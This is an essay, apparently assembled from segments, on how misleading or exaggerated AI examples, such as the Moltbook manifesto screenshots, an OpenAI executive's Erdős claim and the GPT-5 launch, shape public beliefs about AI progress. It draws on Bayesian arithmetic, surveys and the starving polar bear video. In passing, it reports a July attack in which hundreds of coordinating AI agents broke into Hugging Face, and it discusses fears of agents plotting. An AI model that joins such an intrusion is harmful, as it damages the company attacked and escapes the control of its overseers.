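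People didn't write everything on Moltbook, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* reports that its author's own agent, when asked to take part, made comments much like the others. It argues that comments appeared too quickly for people to have typed them all. It suggests that some owners let their agents post about anything, while others gave them a topic or the exact words, and it warns that any particularly interesting post might have been a person's idea. The speed of the comments doesn't rule out a few people directing thousands of agents, and the security company Wiz found about 88 registered agents for every human owner.

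The posts that alarmed people were not typical. When Astral Codex Ten looked at the posts, the most popular was about a routine programming job, and the second most popular was a complaint, in Chinese, about forgetting things. A reader who picked 50 posts at random would probably have been less frightened than one who saw only the manifesto.

Karpathy soon called Moltbook a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their own computers. He accepted that many posts were fake or had been prompted by people trying to earn advertising money. He still defended his excitement, saying that people disagreed about the site because some look at the "current point" and others at the "current slope". About 150,000 fairly capable agents, each with its own tools and knowledge, were sharing one public space, which he said was unprecedented. He conceded that he might have overhyped what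 people could see that day, but maintained that he was not overhyping large networks of agents in principle.

He isn't always optimistic about AI. Three months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported his forecast that artificial general intelligence was ten years away, a long timeline by Silicon Valley's standards.

Karpathy's distinction is sound, but Moltbook alone couldn't show a slope. Astral Codex Ten provides an earlier comparison, a forum where bots had imitated Reddit users long before Moltbook. The advance in Moltbook was that the agents were in some sense playing themselves, with experiences from their own work. Their ability to run somebody's computer and take part in a website, which could be shown without fake screenshots, is better evidence of progress than anything they wrote about humanity.

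Karpathy also warned that the effects of agents sharing a common space would be hard to predict. Anyone whom Moltbook had persuaded to take groups of agents seriously was better prepared for July's attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together to break into the company. The agents on Moltbook could influence one another, but they coordinated much less. For example, Astral Codex Ten's follow-up, *Moltbook*, describes an agent called Eudaemon that picked up the Islamic idea of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from another agent and then brought it up constantly.

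Moltbook probably corrected people who thought AI systems only answer questions, and misled people who already suspected AI systems of plotting. It may also have left many opinions unchanged. The technologist Perry Metzger compared it to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they expect to see in an ink blot. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which is critical of claims about AI, similarly argued that people were reading emergence (new abilities that nobody had programmed) into the agents' text. If Moltbook made both enthusiasts and sceptics surer of their views, it did not move public understanding in a single direction.

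### The problems GPT-5 didn't solve

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems for others to solve. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website he started for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine. He marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, so an "open" problem may already have been solved in a paper he hasn't read.

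One evening in October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

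eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the story grew. Sellke wrote that the ten problems had been "listed as open", which was true. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had indeed found solutions, but other people had already solved the problems.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it "embarrassing", and the post soon disappeared (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Bloom added that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was already useful and impressive, so there was no need to exaggerate.

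The correction could also mislead people. The columnist Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". It was good evidence that OpenAI's executives had been careless, but it revealed little about how fast the models were improving. Over the next 13 months, AI systems produced a series of real results:

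| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI solves Erdős problem 728 largely by itself, using existing methods |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces ten results by GPT-6 Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems |
| October 2026 | OpenAI claims that an unreleased model has solved at least 372 problems from across mathematics |
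| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude |

The mathematician Terence Tao posted that the January result was a genuine increase in capability, though he also noted that similar results already existed. The last result is the most striking because the Riemann hypothesis is among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Alpöge's proof is far too long for a person to check. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organization that develops Lean ran the check and had "full confidence" in the proof.

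When OpenAI announced Astra's results in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) still reminded readers of Weil's claim and pointed out that none of the ten had been peer reviewed.

A list of successes can't show how often AI succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." The age of a problem can also mislead people. The Decoder reports Tao's warning that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

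Epoch AI therefore ran a test and reported every failure. Bloom, who had corrected Weil, chose 68 open Erdős problems that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models, which each had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

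Epoch gave Astra further attempts, many with bigger budgets. Astra then solved three more problems, for a total of five, at a cost of over $220,000 including all the failures. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, while 172 attempts at other problems failed.

The drop from Weil's ten solutions to Astra's two doesn't show that AI had got worse, because GPT-5 had found old solutions to mostly obscure problems, while Astra had to produce new solutions to important ones. The test may also understate Astra's ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. The unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean.

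Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, soon after the test, and that OpenAI's October release solved many of them at once. OpenAI had given its agents 4,000 problems for that release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so 372 solutions would be a success rate of about 9%. Only 127 came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI didn't publish which problems its agents had failed to solve.

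Weil's claim was wrong about AI's ability in October 2025 and gave no information about its reliability. But readers who had expected AI to be useless to research mathematicians for decades moved in the right direction if they concluded from the claim that it would soon help them. They could have reached the same view without believing anything false. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Nature, was unimpressed by what AI had achieved so far but thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential.

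### GPT-5's launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about a successor to GPT-4. The launch went badly. The presentation included bar charts whose bars didn't match the numbers on them. The software that chose between a fast model and a slower, more careful one broke on the first day, which made ChatGPT's answers worse. OpenAI also withdrew older models that many people liked, then restored one after complaints.

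These faults were real, but many people concluded from them that AI progress was slowing or had stopped. The pessimism lasted into the autumn. In October, Fortune quoted the podcast host John Coogan, who thought the technology community was "experiencing whiplash" after Karpathy's ten-year forecast and the AI pioneer Richard Sutton's description of language models as a "dead end".

After GPT-5, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index continued at close to the pace seen since September 2024. GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, that is a rise of 16 points in 13 months. Two of the three newer models came from OpenAI, so the company kept improving along with its rivals.

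People were partly mistaken because they treated faults in the launch as faults in the technology. A badly drawn chart is evidence about the people who prepared the slides, and a broken switch can make an excellent model look stupid. The name probably misled people too. "GPT-5" suggested a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released several models better than GPT-4 in between. Each step was small, but they added up to a large improvement.

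People who had expected GPT-5 to match human intelligence at everything were right to lower their expectations after its launch. If they also decided that AI wouldn't improve much more, they corrected their view of its current abilities but misjudged its rate of progress. People who meant only that GPT-5 wouldn't transform their own work had a better case, since high test scores may not carry over to real jobs.

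### How far a demonstration should move an estimate

Suppose a viewer thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and then sees an impressive demonstration. She would have a 90% chance of seeing one like it if progress were fast, and a 60% chance if it were slow, because companies publish their best clips either way. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives

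$$P(\text{fast}\mid\text{demonstration})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.6$$

In 200 such situations, 100 with fast progress and 100 with slow progress, the viewer would see the demonstration in 90 of the fast cases and 60 of the slow ones. Progress would therefore be fast in 90 of the 150 cases in which the viewer saw the demonstration, or 60%.

A viewer whose confidence in fast progress rises from 50% to 90% has moved in the right direction, but four times as far as she should. She may have noticed that the demonstration is very likely if progress is fast and forgotten to ask how likely it is if progress is slow. The demonstration would have to be nine times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress to justify 90%, but it is only one and a half times as likely.

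Even people who start from very different beliefs should move only a little:

| Belief in fast progress before | Belief after |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% |

It would take six independent demonstrations like this one to justify raising somebody's confidence from 50% to above 90%. Six clips from the same launch event would count for much less, because the same company chose them all.

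Overreacting can be worse than ignoring the demonstration. One can score a belief by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting fast progress as 1 and slow progress as 0, so that a lower score is better. If progress turns out to be fast in 60% of such cases, the scores are:

| Belief after the demonstration | Score if progress is fast | Score if progress is slow | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
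| 50% (ignores it) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% (follows Bayes' rule) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% (overreacts) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

Any viewer whose confidence in fast progress rises above 70%, including the one at 90%, scores worse on average than a viewer who learned nothing. But when progress is fast, the viewer at 90% scores best of the three and will probably look the wisest afterwards.

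### Would the example have circulated anyway?

Before forgiving a 2025 exaggeration because it pointed towards rapid progress, a reader in late 2026 can ask whether the same example would have circulated if progress had stopped. The 60% in the Bayesian calculation is the probability that it would have. If an example was just as likely to circulate without progress as with it, it should not change the viewer's estimate, even if the trend later goes the way it suggested.

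A fake screenshot of a Moltbook manifesto is not evidence of AI progress, because somebody could have written the words and made the image in any year without AI. The site itself is better evidence, because it depended on agents that could operate a computer, and such agents would probably not have been so common if AI had stopped improving in 2023.

Weil's claim also has a true part and a false part. The false part is no evidence of progress, because an executive whose models had stopped improving would have had at least as much reason to exaggerate. The true part is some evidence, since GPT-5 had quickly found papers that Sawhney would previously have searched for on Google. A reader who knew only the true part would have had all the evidence in Weil's post and no false belief to correct later.

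The GPT-5 launch could easily have had the same faults if progress had been continuing, since a company can prepare bad slides for a very good model. The faults were therefore weak evidence of a stall even before the index rose.

The answer also depends on when progress is supposed to have stopped. Weil's post would have been the same if progress had stopped the next day, and nothing in it depended on the unit distance proof, which came seven months later. An example from October 2025 is at most evidence about progress up to that month, and using it to forecast later progress also requires assuming that the trend will continue.

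Hindsight also affects which examples people remember. Suppose that in 2025 people made ten false claims that suggested rapid progress and ten that suggested a stall. Whatever happened next, ten of the twenty would seem to have pointed the right way, even if nobody who made them knew anything about the future. If AI had made no further progress in mathematics, people would now remember Weil's post as hype and Olson's column as foresight.

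## Whether such examples help or harm public understanding

Suppose a campaigner thinks people take AI progress too lightly, so she shares a clip of an AI system that she knows to be misleading. To defend this on the grounds that it improves public understanding, she has to make four claims:

- The public underestimates how fast AI is improving.
- Accurate statistics and arguments don't change people's minds enough.
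- The misleading clip moves people closer to the truth.
- Correcting the clip later will cost less than it gained.

Her defence works only if all four are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%.

Her critics can reply that people who learn a false explanation will support the wrong remedies. They can add that people who discover one exaggeration will doubt accurate warnings too, and that communicators who get used to exaggerating will stop checking their facts.

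### Does the public underestimate the pace?

The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good forecasting record. It asked them when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

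The three groups nearly agreed about the near future. The best system could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate when the survey began, and all three groups expected this to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards:

| Group | Task length expected by the end of 2026 | Year expected for 8 hours | Doubling time this implies after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
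| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.4 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.3 years |

The last column combines the two median forecasts, using the middle of the named year as the end date. Most respondents probably didn't calculate this figure. Still, METR had been measuring a doubling roughly every four months, so all three groups' forecasts implied a sharp slowdown, and the public's implied that progress would almost stop.

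On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours in late October 2026. The public's date looks much too late unless progress slows abruptly, and the experts' may be too late as well.

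The question was about METR's tests, but some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary office work. If so, an answer of 2037 would be easier to defend, because Naam estimates that inside AI companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks much shorter than those in METR's tests.

Other surveys suggest that people don't expect AI to transform society soon. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that the Swedish public largely considered progress in fields such as medicine probable but more dramatic changes to society unlikely. According to the study, nobody knows how informed these guesses are, and the wording of such questions can change the answers a great deal.

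People can underestimate the pace of AI and still worry about it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found that they knew little about AI but were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs. The campaigner is probably right that most people expect too little progress, but a frightening clip may mostly add to their existing fear of AI.

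### Can accurate information change people's minds?

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and also prompting him to explain his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

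Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and afterwards. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

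| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The median estimate rose much more than the average, from 50% to 70%, but partly because people chose from seven wide ranges. Most of the audience (61%) chose the same range both times.

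The survey has serious limits. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93% already agreed that preventing it should be a global priority. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the average rise across all respondents was about 4 points. The study had no comparison group, and one of the two people who wrote it had given the talk.

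The survey also asked about the danger of AI. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, but AI researchers gave a median of 5% when a 2023 survey asked them a similar question, so the Harvard audience moved further from the researchers' view. The result shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' opinions, but not that it makes those opinions more accurate.

Wilson's pilot study got a stronger response in much less time. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, reports that 79% of participants said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Participants reported for themselves how their views had changed, which probably exaggerates the effect because they could guess which answer he hoped for.

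An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closer to testing beliefs about pace. In March 2024 they told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026. They told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three messages taken together increased concern about unemployment, but an earlier date generally caused no more concern than a later one. None of the dates changed which policies people supported.

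UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 message significantly increased worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable. This doesn't prove that the 2060 message worked better than the 2026 one, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one can be small. But it counts against the idea that bringing the date forward gets more attention.

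In other studies, people do respond to accurate information. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation is likely to affect jobs, which made them less worried. Policy views are harder to change. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) summarizes three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which telling people about automation did not increase their support for preparing workers for it. But the campaigner's defence doesn't depend on policy views, because she claims only to be improving what people know.

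Accurate information therefore seems to work better than she assumes, at least on people who are new to the subject. Her best reply is that they soon forget it, as participants forgot the statistics in the experiment with product reviews. But she could repeat the accurate figure or find a true story that people will remember.

### Do misleading examples move people closer to the truth?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

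| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

OpenAI's false claim about the Erdős problems and the fake screenshots from Moltbook appeared between the two surveys. If the public had learned much about AI progress from such examples, its forecast should have risen by more than 0.07. The superforecasters, who presumably follow the evidence more closely, raised theirs by more than five times as much.

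This is weak evidence against misleading examples. Many people may never have heard of either episode, and the troubled launch of GPT-5 could have lowered their forecasts. The question was also about AI's importance, not its speed. But measurements that support the opposite conclusion are hard to find, so the campaigner is relying on an effect that nobody has shown.

A frightening clip, such as a fake video of an AI attack, might move the public closer to experts on the pace of AI progress but further from them on whether AI will do more good than harm. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The experts could be wrong about AI's effects, and many of them work on AI and have reasons to think well of it. But a campaigner who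 cites their forecasts about pace should not ignore their forecasts about effects.

The defence also wrongly compares a misleading story with a dull statistic rather than with a true story. By late 2026 there were plenty of true stories about AI, such as the proof on the unit distance problem and the attack on Hugging Face, so a campaigner who chooses a false one has to explain what it adds. The defence is stronger when a trend is real but nobody has yet filmed a clear case of it, a problem two wildlife photographers faced in the Arctic in 2017.

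### The starving polar bear

In August 2017, Paul Nicklen and Cristina Mittermeier filmed an emaciated polar bear searching for food among empty fuel drums on Somerset Island, in northern Canada. They had founded the conservation group SeaLegacy and wanted pictures that would convey the urgency of climate change.

When Nicklen posted the video on Instagram, he wrote, "This is what starvation looks like." He said scientists feared polar bears would die out within a century, and he asked people to reduce their carbon emissions, but he didn't claim that climate change had starved this bear. National Geographic then published the video with a new opening line, "This is what climate change looks like." The video became the most viewed on the magazine's website.

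In *Starving-Polar-Bear Photographer Recalls What Went Wrong*, Mittermeier (2018) admits that she can't say the bear was starving because of climate change, and thinks National Geographic "went too far with the caption". The magazine said the same in an editor's note. It edited the video's text on 1 June 2018, nearly six months after publication, according to a correction on the original article, *Heart-Wrenching Video Shows Starving Polar Bear on Iceless Land* (Gibbens, 2017).

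Polar bears hunt from sea ice, and scientists expect more of them to starve as it shrinks. The video may therefore have given viewers a roughly correct impression, but it was poor evidence of the trend. Starvation is a common natural cause of death for polar bears, as the scientists who reviewed the article for Science Feedback explained. Someone could have filmed a starving bear even if the ice had not been shrinking.

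SeaLegacy estimates that its footage reached 2.5 billion people, about a third of the world's population. That estimate seems to count everyone who might have seen a report about it. Radio Canada International's *National Geographic polar bear apology proves colonialist attitudes towards Inuit remain* (2018) reports that the video had more than 1.6 million views on the magazine's YouTube channel. Neither number measures what viewers learned.

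Some people drew the wrong conclusion. Mittermeier recalls people angrily asking why the team hadn't fed the bear, covered it with blankets or taken it to a vet. She says none of this would have saved it, and it would have done nothing for other bears. This seems to support the critics' claim that misleading examples lead people to the wrong remedies.

But the false caption probably wasn't to blame. It named climate change as the cause, so anyone who believed it should have asked for lower emissions. The people who wanted to call a vet were reacting to the sight of one suffering animal and might have reacted the same way to an accurate caption.

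False explanations of AI can do more direct damage. Someone who believed the Moltbook manifestos might demand that companies stop their agents from plotting, which would not fix the site's more obvious problem, a security flaw that let strangers post as any agent.

In *VET*, Morris (2026) argues that both hype and doom can lead people to bad decisions. People who expect AI to make everyone rich within a few years may change how they save, invest or choose a career. People who expect it to kill everyone may reject safe uses of it in medicine. She also worries that distant catastrophes distract people from nearer problems, such as the effects of AI on their health and relationships. These risks are plausible, but Morris reasons from individual cases and does not measure how often these harms occur.

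How much a false explanation matters depends on what people need to decide. An accountant wondering whether to learn to use AI tools mainly needs to know how fast they are improving, so a misleading example could help him if it corrects his estimate. A legislator writing rules for AI agents needs to know why they misbehave, so the same example could lead her to write a useless law.

### What exposure does to trust

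Mittermeier wrote that people who deny climate change treated the video as "yet another example of environmentalist exaggeration". TheBlaze (2018), a conservative American outlet, reported her account as a photographer questioning the "liberal climate change narrative", although she had repeated in her article that melting ice would starve many more bears. Her honesty about one bear gave her opponents a way to attack that conclusion.

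Such episodes may not change many people's minds. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that 72% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. Between those years, hackers published more than 1,000 emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, in a 2009 controversy known as Climategate, and critics found errors in a report by the United Nations' climate panel. Neither controversy seems to have had a lasting effect on the national figure.

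Average trust can stay steady even when one group loses trust. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* examined how learning that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president affected Americans' trust. Donald Trump's supporters lost trust in *Nature* and, to a much smaller extent, in American scientists generally. The estimated effect was −0.130 on whether they thought scientists were well informed (95% interval −0.234 to −0.026) and −0.161 on whether they thought scientists were unbiased (−0.262 to −0.060). Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not clearly change.

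This result shows that one organization's choice can reduce trust in others, although the choice here was an endorsement, not an exaggeration. The people who lost trust in scientists also trusted them less to begin with. Similarly, if a campaigner is caught exaggerating, the people most likely to turn against her are probably the sceptics she hoped to persuade.

Milder forms of advocacy may do no harm. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* showed people a post about a scientific study, with or without statements about what people should do. Trust in science afterwards averaged 3.72 in both groups, and the 95% interval for the difference runs only from −0.06 to 0.05. The paper also found no significant difference in how credible people thought the scientist was.

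Admitting a mistake may even increase trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers seemed more trustworthy and credible when they criticized their own work and said they intended to reform. But it also describes an earlier study in which people who learned about proposed reforms in psychology trusted psychologists less, perhaps because they were surprised that the field hadn't already adopted them. An admission may also help only people who make it before someone else exposes them, which OpenAI's Kevin Weil did not do.

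None of these studies gave people an exaggeration and later told them the truth, so they only suggest how much harm this might do. The harm seems to be small for the public as a whole and larger among people who were already suspicious.

Exaggeration could do more harm to public understanding when it continues for years, as it did with self-driving cars. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving "almost…a solved problem" in 2015, and that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2017 that it could happen "right now". That didn't happen, and by 2022 some people had concluded that such cars were making no progress.

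That was too pessimistic. Morris notes that Waymo's driverless taxis now operate in several cities and, according to Waymo's own data, have a better safety record than human drivers. She thinks public misunderstanding of this record is one reason the cars are spreading slowly, along with regulation, a lack of infrastructure and fears for drivers' jobs. Nobody knows how much of the distrust came from the broken promises. But Musk and Huang were right that driverless cars were coming, though they expected them too soon, and their predictions don't seem to have made people better judges of the technology when it arrived.

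Repeated false alarms can do harm even if everyone responds to them sensibly. Suppose that acting on a warning costs a person 1 unit and prevents any damage, while ignoring a true warning costs 10. Acting is worthwhile if more than one warning in ten is true. Now suppose campaigners add 150 false warnings to 100 others, of which 20 are true:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 250 |
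| True warnings | 20 | 20 |
| Share that are true | 20% | 8% |
| Cost of acting on all of them | 100 | 250 |
| Cost of ignoring all of them | 200 | 200 |
| Sensible response | Act | Ignore |

The public's loss doubles from 100 to 200, because people now do best by ignoring every warning, including the 20 true ones. Each campaigner adds only a little to the problem, and most of the harm falls on the people whose warnings were accurate. This assumes that the public can't tell the campaigners apart. If people remember who misled them, they can ignore those campaigners and keep listening to the others, so the harm depends heavily on whether distrust spreads from one source to a whole field.

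There is less evidence that communicators who exaggerate lose the habit of checking. Thais describes how the money and short deadlines in AI research reward people for overstating the speed and originality of their work and playing down safety concerns. That explains why people exaggerate, but not whether doing it once makes them more careless the next time.

The polar bear case is evidence against the critics' claim, because Mittermeier resolved, after being caught, to make her intentions clear when she next shared such a picture. The claim is more convincing about people who exaggerate and are never caught, or who still get the attention they wanted, since they have little reason to change.

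### Schneider's double ethical bind

In a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists face a "double ethical bind". They have a duty to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but as human beings they also want to prevent disasters. To do that they need public support, which requires media coverage, so he said they "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

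His critics usually left out the last sentence. Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) discusses how people cut the passage to make him seem to advocate exaggeration. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and attributed to him a sentence he never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the mistake only after the newsletter had gone to print.

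The words "we have to" make the passage sound like advice, even with the last sentence restored. But Schneider (1996), replying to Simon in the American Physical Society's newsletter, explains that he was complaining about media that give nobody enough time to be both honest and effective. He says he had campaigned against the idea that the ends justify the means.

Schneider proposed two ways out of the bind. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty in a few words. The other was to write at several lengths, from short editorials to articles and books, so that anyone who heard the short version could read about the uncertainties in a longer one. He also wanted scientists to separate the scientific questions of what can happen and how likely it is from the question of what people should do about it, which depends on their values.

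His proposals are better than deliberate exaggeration, but they solve different parts of the problem. A good metaphor reaches everyone who hears it, while the longer articles and books help only the few people who look for them. Most of those who saw the polar bear on their phones would not have read a book about sea ice. The articles and books do protect the scientist's reputation, because anyone who accuses him of hiding his doubts can find them in print. But that protection is limited, as Schneider's full statement had been in print for years when Simon misquoted him.

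### Does it help to say that an example is unusual?

A middle position lets people use an unusual example if they say it is unusual. Under this rule, National Geographic could have shown the same bear with the caption "We don't know why this bear is starving, but scientists expect more bears to starve as the ice melts." This would have been honest and probably almost as moving.

Viewers might not have taken in a caption, however. In the experiments with the welfare recipient and the prison guard, people generalized from the case even when the researchers had told them it was atypical. A caption might therefore do little for the audience, even if adding it eases the communicator's conscience.

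Captions can also get lost. Nicklen's was careful, but that didn't help people who saw only National Geographic's version. Anyone who reposts a clip of a robot can likewise cut the note that the robot took 50 attempts.

Putting the warning in the video itself may work better. If a robot cleared the table in only 3 of 50 attempts, its makers could show all 50 at once in a grid, so that viewers saw the 47 failures alongside the three successes. The failures would be as vivid as the successes, and the video would be harder to crop without somebody noticing. A company trying to sell the robot has little reason to do this, but a journalist or a campaigner could ask for the footage.

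The middle position applies to examples that are real but unusual, not to fakes. If the people who circulated the Moltbook screenshots had labelled them as fake, readers would have had no reason to take them as evidence about AI agents.

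## Crediting a trend to one model, company or cause

*Misattribution* is crediting a trend to one cause when other causes produced much or all of it. When an AI system does something that earlier systems couldn't do reliably, people usually credit the company that made it. They may be right, but several companies improve their models at about the same time, using much of the same published research and similar chips, and one of them has to be the first to reach any given capability.

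Someone can wrongly credit AI progress to one company and still be right about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The mistake matters most when they predict what would happen without that company. A minister who believes one firm is behind all the progress will expect progress to stop if that firm pauses.

### How steady progress looks like a leap

Suppose five AI models come out four months apart, each with twice the time horizon of the one before. In the simplest version of METR's curve, where β is 1, a model with a horizon of *h* hours succeeds at an eight-hour task with probability

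$$P = \frac{1}{1+8/h}$$

Suppose also that a success saves a person eight hours of work and a failure saves none, but explaining the task and checking the result take five hours either way.

| Model | Horizon | Success on an eight-hour task | Average hours saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 20% | −3.4 |
| B | 4 hours | 33% | −2.3 |
| C | 8 hours | 50% | −1.0 |
| D | 16 hours | 67% | +0.3 |
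| E | 32 hours | 80% | +1.4 |

Of models A, B, C and D, only D is worth using for this task, so users will probably remember it as the breakthrough, even though C raised the success rate by the same 17 points. If each model came from a different company, D's maker will get credit for three doublings when it was responsible for one.

Different users may see the leap in different models. If explaining and checking took three and a half hours, C would be the first model worth using, and if they took six hours, it would be E. A programmer who can test code automatically might therefore notice the leap eight months before a lawyer who has to read every page.

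Tests can create the same illusion. Many benchmarks mark each answer as either right or wrong, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how this can make smooth improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95% to 98%, its chance of solving the problem rises from about 12% to 36% to 67%. The paper advises researchers to give partial credit where they can, and to look at easy and hard problems separately, before claiming that an ability appeared suddenly.

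Researchers disagree about how many sudden jumps in AI abilities are illusions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones, which found no sharp transition on any test. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) looked at models partway through training and rescored two exams with measures that give credit for nearly correct answers. The scores still rose sharply only after the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

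Both findings could be correct. If different kinds of model improve suddenly at different points, an average over thousands of them will look smooth. Luck may also play a part, since according to the survey, repeated training runs of the same model near such a point tend to either clearly succeed or clearly fail.

The choice of accuracy target also affects how fast progress seems. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the computing power needed to recognize 60% of pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the computing power needed to reach 88% halved about every three weeks.

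### ChatGPT

OpenAI says it built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training in early 2022, but when the company released the chatbot at the end of that November, many people thought AI had suddenly learned to talk. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some OpenAI employees expected a chatbot based on a two-year-old model to seem boring. Meta had already released a chatbot, BlenderBot, which flopped.

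Two months after its release, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to two people who knew the figures. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million. The two figures may be based on different measures, but either would make ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing products ever.

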